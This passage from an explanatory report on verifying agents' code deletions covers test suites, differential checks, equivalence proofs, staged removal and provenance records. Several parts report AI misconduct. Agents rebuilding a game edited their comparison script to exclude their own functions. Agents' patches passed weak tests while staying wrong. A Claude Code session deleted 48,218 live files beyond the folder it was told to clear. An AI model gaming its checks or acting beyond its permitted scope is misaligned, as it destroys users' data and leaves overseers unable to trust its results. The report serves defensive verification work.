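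To estimate *r*, the team can delete a random sample of units that it knows are needed, one at a time, and count how many deletions the test suite rejects. If it rejects 60 of 100, the Wilson interval for *r* is about 50% to 69%. If 80% of proposed deletions are safe, between 89% and 93% of those that pass would then be safe. The estimate of *r* is probably too high, because code that everyone knows is needed tends to have more tests than code that looks dead. The live items in the team's private test set would be a more realistic sample.

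### DelScout and the order of candidates

DelScout, a system described in *The Order Is the Guarantee* (August 2026), uses tests to search for removable code in short Python programs. Each candidate is a single complete statement. DelScout deletes the candidate from a copy of the program and runs the tests. It keeps the first deletion that passes and stops, or gives up after a fixed number of candidates.

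Two methods rank statements as candidates for deletion. A fixed rule, which the paper calls static, usually puts the shortest statements first. A small language model, trained on the results of trial deletions in other programs, ranks statements by how likely the tests are to pass without them. The model's input includes each statement and up to 24 lines of code on either side. Its ranking affects which deletions are tried, but the test results alone determine whether a deletion is accepted.

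The paper compares two ways to combine the rankings. In the mixture, DelScout tries three static candidates and then two from the model, which keeps to the same limit of five as the static rule alone. In the static-first order, it tries five static candidates and, if all of them fail, up to two from the model.

The static-first order cannot lose a deletion that the static rule would have found. If the static rule alone accepts one of its five candidates, DelScout accepts the same one from the longer list, because that list begins with the same candidates in the same order and DelScout stops at the first one that passes. It reaches the model's candidates only if all five static candidates fail, and then the model's candidates can only add a deletion. The acceptance rate, which the paper calls "coverage", is therefore at least as high as with the static rule alone.

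The proof assumes that a test always gives the same result on the same code, and it covers only whether a deletion passes. When the static rule finds nothing to delete, it leaves the program unchanged, but the static-first order may then accept an unsafe deletion.

No such proof is possible for the mixture, because it drops two static candidates, and in some program one of those may be the only deletion that passes. The mixture still did better in all nine runs on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. It found an acceptable deletion in an average of 77.1 of about 500 programs, compared with 70.4 for the static rule. In one matched comparison, it also needed slightly fewer test runs, because the search stops as soon as it succeeds.

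The gain disappeared under MBPP+, which has stronger tests for the same kind of program.

| Candidates tried | Accepted with the original tests (about 500 programs) | Accepted with MBPP+ tests (170 programs) | Passed the original tests but failed MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five static | 70.4 | 11 | 3 |
| Three static, two from the model | 77.1 | 11 | 7 |

On those 170 programs, the model's suggestions led to four more deletions that passed only the weaker tests and no more that passed the stronger ones. The counts are small, and the 170 programs may differ from the rest, so some of the original gain may still be real. But the kind of code the model found gives some reason to doubt the gain. In one comparison, the static rule removed 19 conditional statements and a mixture removed 31, and conditional statements often handle unusual inputs that a weak test suite is likely to omit.

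Trying several deletions also gives the tests more chances to miss a fault. Suppose a program contains nothing that is safe to delete, and the test suite rejects 60% of unsafe deletions. Each attempt has a 40% chance of passing, and if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the suite rejects 90%, that chance is still 41%. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will therefore tend to find the gaps in the tests. A team should record the failed attempts as well as the accepted deletion.

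On three other benchmarks, the static-first order raised the average acceptance rate by 0.2, 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points and increased the number of test runs by 62.5%, 4.8% and 24.8%, respectively. The model's ranking alone was unreliable. On HumanEval, one of these benchmarks, its acceptance rate ranged from 59% to 97% depending on the training run, compared with 93% for the static rule.

A high acceptance rate can also come from deletions of little value. On another benchmark, 61 of the 89 deletions the static rule found were unused imports, which ordinary code checkers can find without running any tests. On a stricter version of HumanEval, the static rule removed an average of 56% of each program's text by deleting at most one statement. The paper does not explain this, but HumanEval programs contain long descriptions of what each function should do, and Python treats each description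 as a statement. The static rule used there prefers statements with few references elsewhere, so it probably deleted the descriptions, which would remove documentation that developers need without causing any test to fail.

### How far passing tests overstate correctness

No published study appears to measure how many unsafe deletions ordinary test suites reject. The closest evidence comes from studies of agents' bug fixes, in which researchers wrote better tests or asked people to review patches that had passed the existing tests.

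In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for two versions of SWE-bench. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. After also correcting the program that reads the test results, they identified 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removed the same points from both inputs, so a patch that cleaned each input separately passed. The patch failed when only one input had missing data, because cleaning left the inputs with different lengths.

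In the 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose tests the researchers already knew to be weak, 15.7% of the passing patches were wrong. This is not the error rate for the whole benchmark.

The SWE-ABS researchers applied UTBoost's tests and their own, described above, to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 patches (about 1%), while the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%). The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. When the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches, they found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35.

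The difference between 1% and 20% shows how much the apparent error rate depends on the effort put into the tests. In 53 tasks, the new tests initially required details of the reference patch, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Some tests may still be too strict, and some wrong patches may still pass, so 20% is not a precise figure.

Human reviewers reject even more patches. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 agent-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the agents' patches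 that pass the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, others for breaking other code, and others for not fixing the reported problem, so the result does not mean half of the patches are faulty. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. For a cleanup, however, improving style is part of the purpose, and tests cannot show whether the remaining code is easier to maintain.

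Making tests stricter can cause them to reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for abandoning the benchmark, along with models having seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently, and found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Similarly, a test that imports a dead function by name fails when the function is deleted, even though the deletion is correct.

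OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after the audit found that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to an agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to software engineers. These figures are much lower than the share of tasks that SWE-ABS strengthened, partly because SWE-ABS counted a task as strengthened if its new tests rejected even one patch from 30 agents.

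Tests for a deletion especially need to check behaviour that should stay the same, because a wrong deletion usually causes damage elsewhere, in the code that called what the agent removed. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that the typical task in EDIT-Bench has four tests, which together run 40% of the file, and that 56% of the benchmark's tests check only the code the model was supposed to edit.

Deleting security checks is a particular risk, because a program can handle normal use without them. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on tasks that required secure code. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the functional tests but had a security weakness. One agent had to repair a program that passed text from outside the program to the operating system as a command. It limited the text's length but kept the dangerous call.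 The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on tasks the researchers chose for their security problems, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the weakness in the tests does not depend on who writes the code. If an agent deletes a check that stops customers from opening each other's invoices, a test in which a customer opens their own invoice still passes. To catch the deletion, a test has to attempt the forbidden action and confirm that the program blocks it.

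### What the tests show about `build_tax_report`

In the invented log, all 212 tests in the main repository passed after the agent deleted `build_tax_report`. To check whether the tests run that function, a reviewer can restore it, insert an error in its first line, and rerun the tests. All 212 still pass, because none of them calls the function. If the team had estimated from its records that this deletion had a 70% chance of being safe, the passing tests would not change that estimate.

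The team can check whether the tests miss other deletions by removing another scheduled function that the company certainly needs, such as one that prepares the payroll, and rerunning the tests. If they pass again, the suite cannot detect a missing scheduled job, and the team should not use it to approve any deletion from that file.

A unit test for `build_tax_report` would be weak evidence against deleting the function. It would fail after the deletion, but the agent could reasonably argue that a test for an unused function should be deleted too. The test of scheduled jobs shown earlier is stronger evidence because its failure identifies a caller. That test needs the current configuration file from the other repository. If it used an old copy saved in the main repository, it would miss any job added to the schedule after the copy was made.

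## Comparing behaviour before and after a change

A differential check runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and lists every difference in what they do. It takes the old version's results as the right ones, whereas a test needs someone to write down the right result first. A team can therefore try thousands of inputs for which nobody has written a test.

Most code changes are meant to alter behaviour, so a person has to sort the intended differences from the unintended ones. Deleting dead code is simpler to check because it should not change behaviour, so any difference counts against the deletion until somebody explains it.

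### A difference that the tests miss

This invented function divides a bill, in pence, among several people:

```python
def split_bill(pence, people):
    share, rest = divmod(pence, people)
    shares = [share] * people
    if rest:
        shares[0] += rest
    return shares
```

The second line calculates each person's share and the remainder, and the condition adds any remainder to the first share. An agent notices that no test ever runs the line inside the condition, takes the branch for a leftover, and deletes it. Both existing tests still pass, but a generated input exposes the difference:

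| Input | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 pence, 3 people (existing test) | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 |
| 500 pence, 2 people (existing test) | 250, 250 | 250, 250 |
| 1,000 pence, 3 people (generated) | 334, 333, 333 | 333, 333, 333 |

The new version loses a penny without any error message. A short script can find the fault:

```python
for pence in range(2000):
    for people in range(1, 10):
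        assert old.split_bill(pence, people) == new.split_bill(pence, people)
```

It stops at the first disagreement, which is one penny split between two people. Nobody had to work out the right shares.

### What to compare

Both versions have to start from the same state. If the old version runs first and marks an invoice as paid, the new version will find a paid invoice and behave differently for that reason alone. A how-to guide, CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), therefore gives each version its own copy of the starting data. It also recommends comparing every side effect that matters as well as the returned values, since a deletion can leave those values intact and still do damage:

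| What to compare | Harm that a deletion might cause |
|---|---|
| Returned values | A bill loses a penny |
| Errors | The program accepts an impossible date that it used to reject |
| Files written | A report lacks its last page |
| Database changes | The program saves an order but no record of who placed it |
| Network calls | The customer gets no confirmation email |
| Timing | Without its store of recent results, a page takes ten times as long to load |

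Network calls should go to a stand-in that records them, because running both versions may otherwise send customers every email twice. Running time varies from run to run, so the team should alternate the two versions several times and compare their medians. The number of database queries is often a steadier measure than running time.

### Randomness and clocks

Some programs behave differently each time they run because they use the current time or random numbers. Running the old version twice shows how much its behaviour varies before you compare it with the new version.

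The team can then freeze the clock, fix the seed (the number that determines a program's random sequence), and mask fields that are bound to differ, such as file creation times. CodeReport Global warns that masking too much hides regressions. If a script blanks out every date on an invoice, for example, the comparison will not show that payment is now due a year late.

A fixed seed can cause a false alarm after a deletion. Suppose the dead line is `jitter = random.random()`, which draws a random number that nothing uses. Once the line is gone, the next draw gets the number that `jitter` used to take, and all later draws shift too. The outputs differ but are no worse. Giving each part of the program its own random generator avoids the problem.

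### Where the inputs come from

Recorded traffic consists of real users' requests, which the team replays against both versions. It reflects how people use the program, including habits that testers might not think of. But replaying it requires a copy of the database from the time of the recording, and the requests may contain personal data.

If a replay of 100,000 requests shows no difference, up to 3 in every 100,000 similar requests could still produce one, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. A service that handles a million requests a day could then give 30 wrong answers a day. The rule doesn't cover kinds of request that are missing from the recording.

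Generated inputs can cover cases that users have not yet produced. A random amount split three ways leaves a remainder two times in three, so a test with ten random amounts would miss the fault in `split_bill` only about once in 59,000 runs. Random inputs work badly when the deleted code handles something rare, such as one postcode in a million.

For rare cases, a tool can aim its inputs at the changed lines. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, describe a tool that does this for Python pull requests:

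1. It identifies the changed functions. If one of them is private, it follows the call graph backwards to public functions that lead to it.
2. It gives a language model the change and instructions for calling those functions, and asks for tests that expose a difference.
3. It runs each test on both versions and returns any errors to the model for correction.
4. It marks the changed lines that no test has run and asks for more tests, until coverage reaches 100% or stops improving.

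The tool counts a difference if only one version raises an error, if the two raise different types of error, or if neither raises an error but their outputs differ. It removes timestamps from the outputs and discards any test whose result changes when the test is repeated. Changes to files or databases count only if they affect the test's output or errors.

For each test, the tool measures "union coverage", the share of changed lines that the test runs across both versions:

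coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions)

A pure deletion adds no lines to the new version, so this becomes the share of deleted lines that the test runs in the old version. This helps a reviewer because identical behaviour is weak evidence that the deletion is safe if no test ran the deleted lines.

Hu and colleagues tried the tool on 463 pull requests from four open-source projects and found a behavioural difference in 78.2% of them. They also compared the tool with the test generator from *Testora* (2025), an earlier system for finding regressions, on 439 of the requests.

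| Method | Requests with a difference found | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 | 14,129 |
| Testora with more tests | 277 | 66,948 |
| DiffTestGen | 350 | 15,055 |

Aiming the tests at the changed code helped more than generating nearly five times as many. Most of the gain came from telling the model how to reach that code, which raised the count from 251 to 330 without coverage feedback. One pull request added a single line to an image-processing function in the Keras library. Every test from the other two methods failed to import the function, so none reached the new line.

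DiffTestGen cost about four cents and took 16 minutes per pull request, which is practical for routine use. The pull requests came from ordinary development, so the results don't show how often agents' changes alter behaviour. The tool uses a static call graph to reach private functions, so it would miss any calls missing from the graph. It could test `build_tax_report` by calling it directly, but it would not discover the scheduler.

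### Separating intended from unintended differences

Most developers submit a pull request to change what the program does, so the differences in behaviour found in 78.2% of pull requests don't necessarily indicate a problem. Testora therefore gives a language model the difference and the pull request's description, and asks whether the developer intended the difference. The system found 19 real problems and took 12.3 minutes of computing time per pull request.

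Hu and colleagues used the same classifier on 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. The classifier flagged seven as regressions, and five were real. The project's developers had already found and fixed two of the five. The researchers inspected only the flagged requests, so they did not learn how many regressions the classifier mistook for intended changes.

When removing obsolete code, the team should write down a narrow permitted difference before running the comparison. If the team is removing an old fax-number column from a customer export, the comparison script can drop that column from the old output and require everything else to match. Ignoring all differences in the export would also hide errors such as a missing customer.

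Comparison catches more faults than looking for crashes, but it also produces more false alarms. *DeepDiff* (2026) tested both approaches on security patches, using harmless inputs. Comparing the old and new versions identified 64% of the incorrect patches. Running only the patched version identified 6%, partly because that method flagged a patch only if it failed to build or an input triggered a new vulnerability. The false alarms arose because developers sometimes intentionally change how a program handles harmless inputs. Deleting dead code should produce few such alarms.

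An agent can also deliberately search for a difference in behaviour. In *ADAPT* (2026), an agent writes tests that pass on the new version of a pull request and fail on the old one, to protect the new behaviour from later changes. To challenge a deletion, a team could instead ask for a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. The team should exclude tests that check only whether the deleted name exists, since any deletion would make those fail.

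### Agents' patches compared with developers' patches

Researchers have used differential checks to find wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three agent systems, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

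They then built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the developer's. PatchDiff first runs the existing tests to find functions that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write tests that pass under one and fail under the other. It runs each generated test 20 times under each patch and keeps those that pass every time under one patch and fail at least once under the other. This may keep some unstable tests. A test that failed at random in 5% of runs under either patch would be kept 46% of the time.

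PatchDiff found a behavioural difference in 29.6% of the patches. Running all the existing tests would have missed more than four fifths of these. In a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found 56 with a difference and two general-purpose test generators found none, but technical problems stopped the generators from producing tests for most of the subset.

One of the differences was in SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points too. The developer corrected the check. The agent put the check behind a new condition, so that it no longer ran when evaluation was off. In simplified form, the new code is:

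```python
if evaluate:
    reject_imaginary_points(coords)
```

This is the Guard-and-Go pattern described earlier. The benchmark's tests passed because they used only ordinary points. PatchDiff's test created an imaginary point with evaluation turned off, which the developer's version rejected and the agent's version accepted. Comparing the agent's version with the original program would also have exposed the fault, because the original rejected that point too. A team can therefore catch this kind of regression without a developer's patch.

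An agent's patch can differ from the developer's and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because the issue report did not specify the correct behaviour. Half of the wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

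According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a difference in behaviour is the strongest evidence when the program has to handle the input and the requirements specify the correct result. Generated inputs are often ones the program doesn't have to handle. For example, if a script calls `split_bill` to divide 1,000 pence among −3 people, the old version stops with an error and the shortened one returns an empty list. That difference matters only if some caller can pass a negative number and depends on the error.

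### Proving that two versions agree

Tests compare two versions of code on only a sample of the possible inputs. An equivalence checker tries to cover all of them by translating both versions, *f* and *g*, into logical formulas and using a solver to look for an input *x* where *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). If the solver finds one, the team has a concrete example of the difference. If it proves that none exists, the two versions agree on every input that the formulas describe.

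The method scales poorly. A function with 30 independent conditions has more than a billion paths. A loop may run any number of times, so the checker must either examine a fixed number of repetitions or use a general argument that covers them all. The checker also needs simplified models of databases, other services and functions called by name, and the proof holds only as far as those models are accurate. Because no procedure can settle equivalence for all programs, a checker will sometimes run out of time or return "don't know".

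Comparing one function at a time makes the problem smaller, because the checker can assume that unchanged functions return the same results for the same inputs, without looking inside them. This suits the deletion of a branch or an unused line. It doesn't help when an agent deletes a whole function, because there is no new version to compare, so the check has to be whether anything calls the function.

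Comparing compiled code is an easier way to prove that behaviour is unchanged. Compilers already leave out much unreachable code, so deleting it from the source may not change the machine code of the remaining functions. If the bytes are identical, those functions behave identically on every input. A mismatch may be harmless, for instance if the deletion only shifts line numbers that the program stores for its error messages. The comparison covers only the remaining code, so it would not reveal that code in another repository calls a deleted function.

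### A game rebuilt byte by byte

The developer Maurice Heumann used this kind of comparison in 2026 to check coding agents that were reconstructing the source code of a 2009 game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* summarises Heumann's account and identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2.

In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They translated about 80% of the game, which could start and load maps. But the code had wrong data types and invented logic, and some logic was missing. The reviewing agent had no objective standard and was swayed by the other agents' comments justifying their changes. The team tried to salvage this code, which took longer than starting again would have.

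The team then switched to the compiler that had built the original game. A script compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte. Where the bytes held the address of another function or piece of data, the script checked that both versions referred to the same thing. After almost two more months, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched exactly. Heumann believes the other 16% also behave correctly, but without a match this isn't guaranteed. Cheaper models that had produced very poor code without the check became usable with it.

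The agents also tried to cheat by pasting machine-level instructions into the source code and repeatedly editing the script to exclude their own functions from the comparison. Heumann banned the pasted instructions and had the build system verify a fingerprint of the script against a copy stored out of the agents' reach. A team that uses a differential check to accept deletions should protect the check, the old version and the list of permitted differences in the same way.

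A partial match is much weaker evidence than an exact one, because a program that has lost one security check may be more than 99% similar to the version that had it. When the security company Intezer had agents rebuild a piece of malware, a comparison tool rated the copy 92.8% similar to the original. The researchers call this score "a statement about shape" in Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026), and they compared the behaviour of each function separately.

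### Agreement between versions that are both wrong

A differential check treats the old version as correct, so it accepts changes that preserve old faults. Heumann's matching functions reproduce the original game's bugs. If `split_bill` had always charged the remainder to the wrong person, a cleanup that kept this fault would pass, and one that fixed it would fail. Both versions can also agree because they read the same outdated data.

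Replaying a week of traffic would show no difference after the deletion of `build_tax_report`. A random week has only about a 1 in 13 chance of including a quarterly job. Even in a week when the job runs, a recording of web requests would omit it, because the scheduler starts it directly.

If the test environment includes the scheduler and its current configuration, the team can move the clock forward through a quarter in minutes. The old version would produce a tax report and the new one would not. But somebody has to think to include the scheduler, and a team that knows the scheduler calls functions in this repository could find the caller faster with a text search.

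### Removing code in stages

For code with callers that nobody can list, a team can let normal use supply the inputs:

1. **Log.** Record every call to the suspect code, and what made the call, without changing its behaviour.
2. **Disable.** If no calls appear, put the code behind a switch and turn it off.
3. **Wait.** Leave it off until every known schedule has come round at least once.
4. **Delete.** Remove the code, the switch and the logging together.

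During the second and third stages, `build_tax_report` might begin like this:

```python
def build_tax_report(quarter):
    log_call("build_tax_report")
    if not switch_is_on("tax_report"):
        raise RuntimeError("build_tax_report is disabled")
```

If the logging stage covers the end of a quarter, the call appears in the log and the company still gets its report. If the team has skipped ahead and disabled the function, the job fails, but somebody can turn the function back on and rerun the job within minutes. The staged version also helps with a scheduler that silently skips names it cannot find, because the name still exists, so the scheduler calls the function and the log records the call.

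Returning an empty result from disabled code would be a mistake, because the caller might treat it as a report with no entries. Disabling the code on only some servers limits the damage if the code turns out to be needed, but makes a rare call easier to miss. If the code is disabled on one of eight servers and the quarterly job runs on one of the eight at random, the job will succeed seven times out of eight.

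Staging delays the deletion by months, which is hard to justify for a private function whose possible callers are all in one file. It also creates a risk if nobody ever deletes the code. Knight Capital's old trading code had been out of use for years when the firm reused its flag, which made the code run again. The final deletion should therefore have an owner and a date, and nobody should reuse the flag's name.

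### Comparing the planned scope with the actual one

A team can also compare what an agent is about to delete with what it was supposed to delete. In an incident reported in September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, without touching the live files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the last job was to replace an old test copy of the system. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files.

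The agent wrote a Python script to delete the old copy. According to *AI dostala přístup k počítači* on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but it followed a junction, which is a different kind of link.

| | Files |
|---|---|
| Files in the test copy, which the agent was supposed to delete | 7,332 |
| Live files deleted through the junctions | 48,218 |
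| Total deleted | 55,550 |

The deletion took 103 seconds. It also destroyed the file contents and history stored in the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. This account is based on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

Listing the resolved paths first would have exposed the error. A resolved path is a file's real location after the computer has followed every link. The following check stops if any of those locations is outside the folder that the agent was supposed to clear:

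```python
root = Path("test_copy").resolve()
for path in files_to_delete:
    if not path.resolve().is_relative_to(root):
        raise RuntimeError(f"Outside the test copy: {path.resolve()}")
```

The list has to come from the same code that will delete the files. A separate listing that did not follow junctions would have shown the expected 7,332 files and given false reassurance. Comparing the totals would also have revealed the problem, since the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the test copy contained. Restricting write access to the test copy would have protected the live files even if nobody had looked at the list.

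The same comparison works for source code. Before editing, the agent lists the functions it intends to delete, and afterwards a script compares that list with the functions actually removed. In the invented log, the agent would have listed `build_tax_report` and `format_rate`. The script would have found that `round_cents` was also missing, and could have stopped the change before anyone relied on the outdated test result. It would have accepted the deletion of `build_tax_report`, because that function was on the list.

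## Tracing the inputs behind a judgement

The agent put `build_tax_report` on its list because a search of the main repository had found no callers. The mistake was in the input, because the search left out the repository that holds the scheduler's configuration. Listing the function would have been reasonable if the search had covered every place a caller could be, and each later step followed from that decision.

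An error caused by a flawed input is hard to notice because the input can look exactly like a good one. For example, a search can finish normally and return accurate results for the files it covered, but miss other relevant files. A reviewer who checks only the agent's reasoning will find little wrong with it, so they also have to check what the agent read.

Agents rarely notice a bad input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, gave ten models tasks from online commerce and replaced one tool result in each with a plausible but wrong value. Depending on the model, the success rate was 72% to 83% with the correct value and 28% to 40% with the wrong one. The models noticed a problem and tried to deal with it in only 21% to 34% of runs. They did better when the tool reported an obvious failure at the same point, succeeding in 51% to 56% of runs.

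### Inputs that can mislead a deletion

| Flawed input | Example | Detail that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated search | The tool shows the first 20 of 300 matches, and the only real caller is the 21st | The total number of matches |
| Misdirected search | The agent searches the documentation folder instead of the code | The folder searched |
| Old checkout | A colleague added a caller after the agent copied the repository | The version searched |
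| Missing repository | The only caller is in the scheduler's configuration | The list of repositories searched |
| Short log window | The logs cover 30 days, but the job runs once a quarter | The first and last dates in the logs |
| Wrong specification | A ticket lists the tax report as retired, but the company retired only the printed version | Confirmation from whoever owns the report |

A wrong specification is especially hard to detect from the code. An agent that mistakenly believes the company has retired the report may find the scheduler's entry for it and reasonably delete that too.

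Truncation is easy to miss when a tool's output doesn't show it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave three models tool results with this wording and with a clearer wording that disclosed the limit. With the original wording, 62% of answers to questions of this kind made a false claim, such as giving 20 as the archive's total, compared with none with the clearer wording.

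Another tool in the archive read only the first million characters of a document but reported that it had searched the full text. All the answers based on that wording made unsupported claims, compared with 8% of those based on the clearer version. The clearer versions also included instructions on how to treat the limits, so disclosing the limits may not account for all of the improvement.

Agents that search files face similar problems. Jeffries found that the file-search tool in Hermes, an open-source agent system, cuts off matching lines after 500 characters without marking the cut. If a configuration file stores its whole schedule on one long line, a search for `build_tax_report` could return that line with the function's name missing.

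Faults like these often arise in the software between the agent and its data. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biology tools on ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. It confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. Few came from the agent misreading a result. The audit covered tools that already had suspected faults, so the counts don't show how common such failures are.

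### What "no results" means

An empty search result can mean that nothing calls the function or that the search failed. The exit status, a number that a command returns when it finishes, distinguishes some of these cases. The manual for GNU grep, a widely used text-search program, lists three values:

| Exit status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | grep found at least one matching line |
| 1 | grep found no matching line |
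| 2 | An error occurred |

grep normally returns 2 when an error occurs, but in quiet mode it returns 0 once it finds a match, even if an error also occurred. An agent that keeps only the printed matches cannot tell a search that found nothing from one that failed, because both can leave it with an empty list.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a backup that failed for 60 days in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The operating system was blocking the backup's access to a disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the failure continued because the system recorded their empty output as normal. Wu later changed the tools to save error messages separately and to record denied access as a distinct result.

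*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents in general. Each required piece of evidence gets one of four labels: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If any required item is not resolved, the agent must withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. An empty match counts as proof of absence only if the source covers enough to justify that. Song reports no experiment testing the rule, but it suits deletion, where an agent can easily mistake finding no callers for proof that none exist.

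Exit status cannot expose a misdirected search. A search of the wrong folder returns 1, just as a thorough search for an unused name does. To tell them apart, the agent can run the same search for a function whose caller it already knows about. Suppose the scheduler also runs `prepare_payroll` every month:

```
grep -rn "build_tax_report" main/   # 1 match: the definition
grep -rn "prepare_payroll" main/    # 1 match: the definition
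```

The second search should have found the scheduler's entry for the payroll job. It found only the definition, so this search cannot detect scheduled jobs, and the first result is no evidence that the scheduler doesn't use `build_tax_report`. The two searches together can turn out in three ways:

| Search for `build_tax_report` | Search for `prepare_payroll` | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a caller | Either result | Keep the function, or find out why the call is there |
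| Finds no caller | Finds the known caller | The search can detect scheduled jobs, so the missing match is real evidence |
| Finds no caller | Misses the known caller | Unknown |

The known caller has to resemble the one that the search might miss. A direct call from another file in the main repository would be useless as a test, because the search would find it whether or not it covered the scheduler. Finding the known caller proves only that the search reached the file containing it. If the company keeps its quarterly jobs in a second file, the agent needs a known quarterly job to check that the search covers that file.

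Wu applied the same idea to automated checks by breaking something on purpose to see whether the check for it reported the problem. One check didn't, and the investigation found 67 checks that had "passed" for months without running any code.

### A provenance record for a deletion

Provenance is a record of what went into producing something. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the organisation that maintains the web's technical standards, describes it with three kinds of element:

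| Element | Definition | Examples in a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects | The files in one version of the repository, the search output, the claim that nothing calls the function |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | The search, the test run |
| Agent | Something that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity | The coding agent, the engineer who requested the cleanup |

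Here, "agent" includes people and organisations as well as coding agents. Relations connect the elements. In the example, the search *used* the files of the main repository and *generated* an output, and the coding agent *derived* its claim from that output. Following these relations back from the claim leads to the files it depends on.

W3C points out that a result does not necessarily derive from everything used in producing it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, the finished painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, an agent may open the scheduler's documentation during a cleanup and draw nothing from it. A log that only lists every file the agent opened would make the investigation look more thorough than it was. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between information that influenced a decision and information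 that supports it. A record should therefore link each claim to the specific results that support it.

For the deletion of `build_tax_report`, a minimal record might look like this:

```
claim        nothing calls build_tax_report
request      ticket 318: remove unused report code
commit       4f2a91c (main repository), 12 May
search       grep -rn "build_tax_report" main/
scope        main repository only
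exit status  0
results      1 match, all shown: definition in reports.py
logs         12 April to 11 May, no calls
tests        212 passed, 12 May
file hashes  reports.py 9c1e..., invoices.py 77ab... (as tested)
```

The commit identifies one saved version of the repository. A file hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. The exit status is 0 because grep found the function's own definition, so the record also needs the number and location of the matches.

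The software that runs the agent's commands should fill in everything below the request, because it can copy each command and its result exactly. An agent writing from memory may misreport them, as the studies of agents' reports found.

### Four checks on the record

The reviewer can first check whether the evidence is still up to date. If the main repository has changed since commit `4f2a91c`, someone may have added a caller, so the search has to be run again. For the test result, the reviewer can compare hashes to see whether the files have changed since the tests ran. In the invented log, the agent deleted `round_cents` from `invoices.py` after its last test run, so the delivered file no longer matches the recorded hash.

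Dates are essential here because an outdated result looks the same as a current one. Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from their experiment because the models had no dated evidence to identify them by.

The reviewer next checks whether the inputs are complete. The search covered one repository, which the reviewer can compare with a list of all the company's repositories. The logs cover 30 days, so they could miss a quarterly job. The search output is complete, because the record shows that grep returned one match and displayed it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) explains that a tool that stops at the first match returns one record whether one fits or several do, so only a count or a full list can show that there are no others.

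The third check compares the wording of the claim with its source. As in the earlier check of the agent's report, the search supports the claim only for the main repository. The record further limits that support to commit `4f2a91c`.

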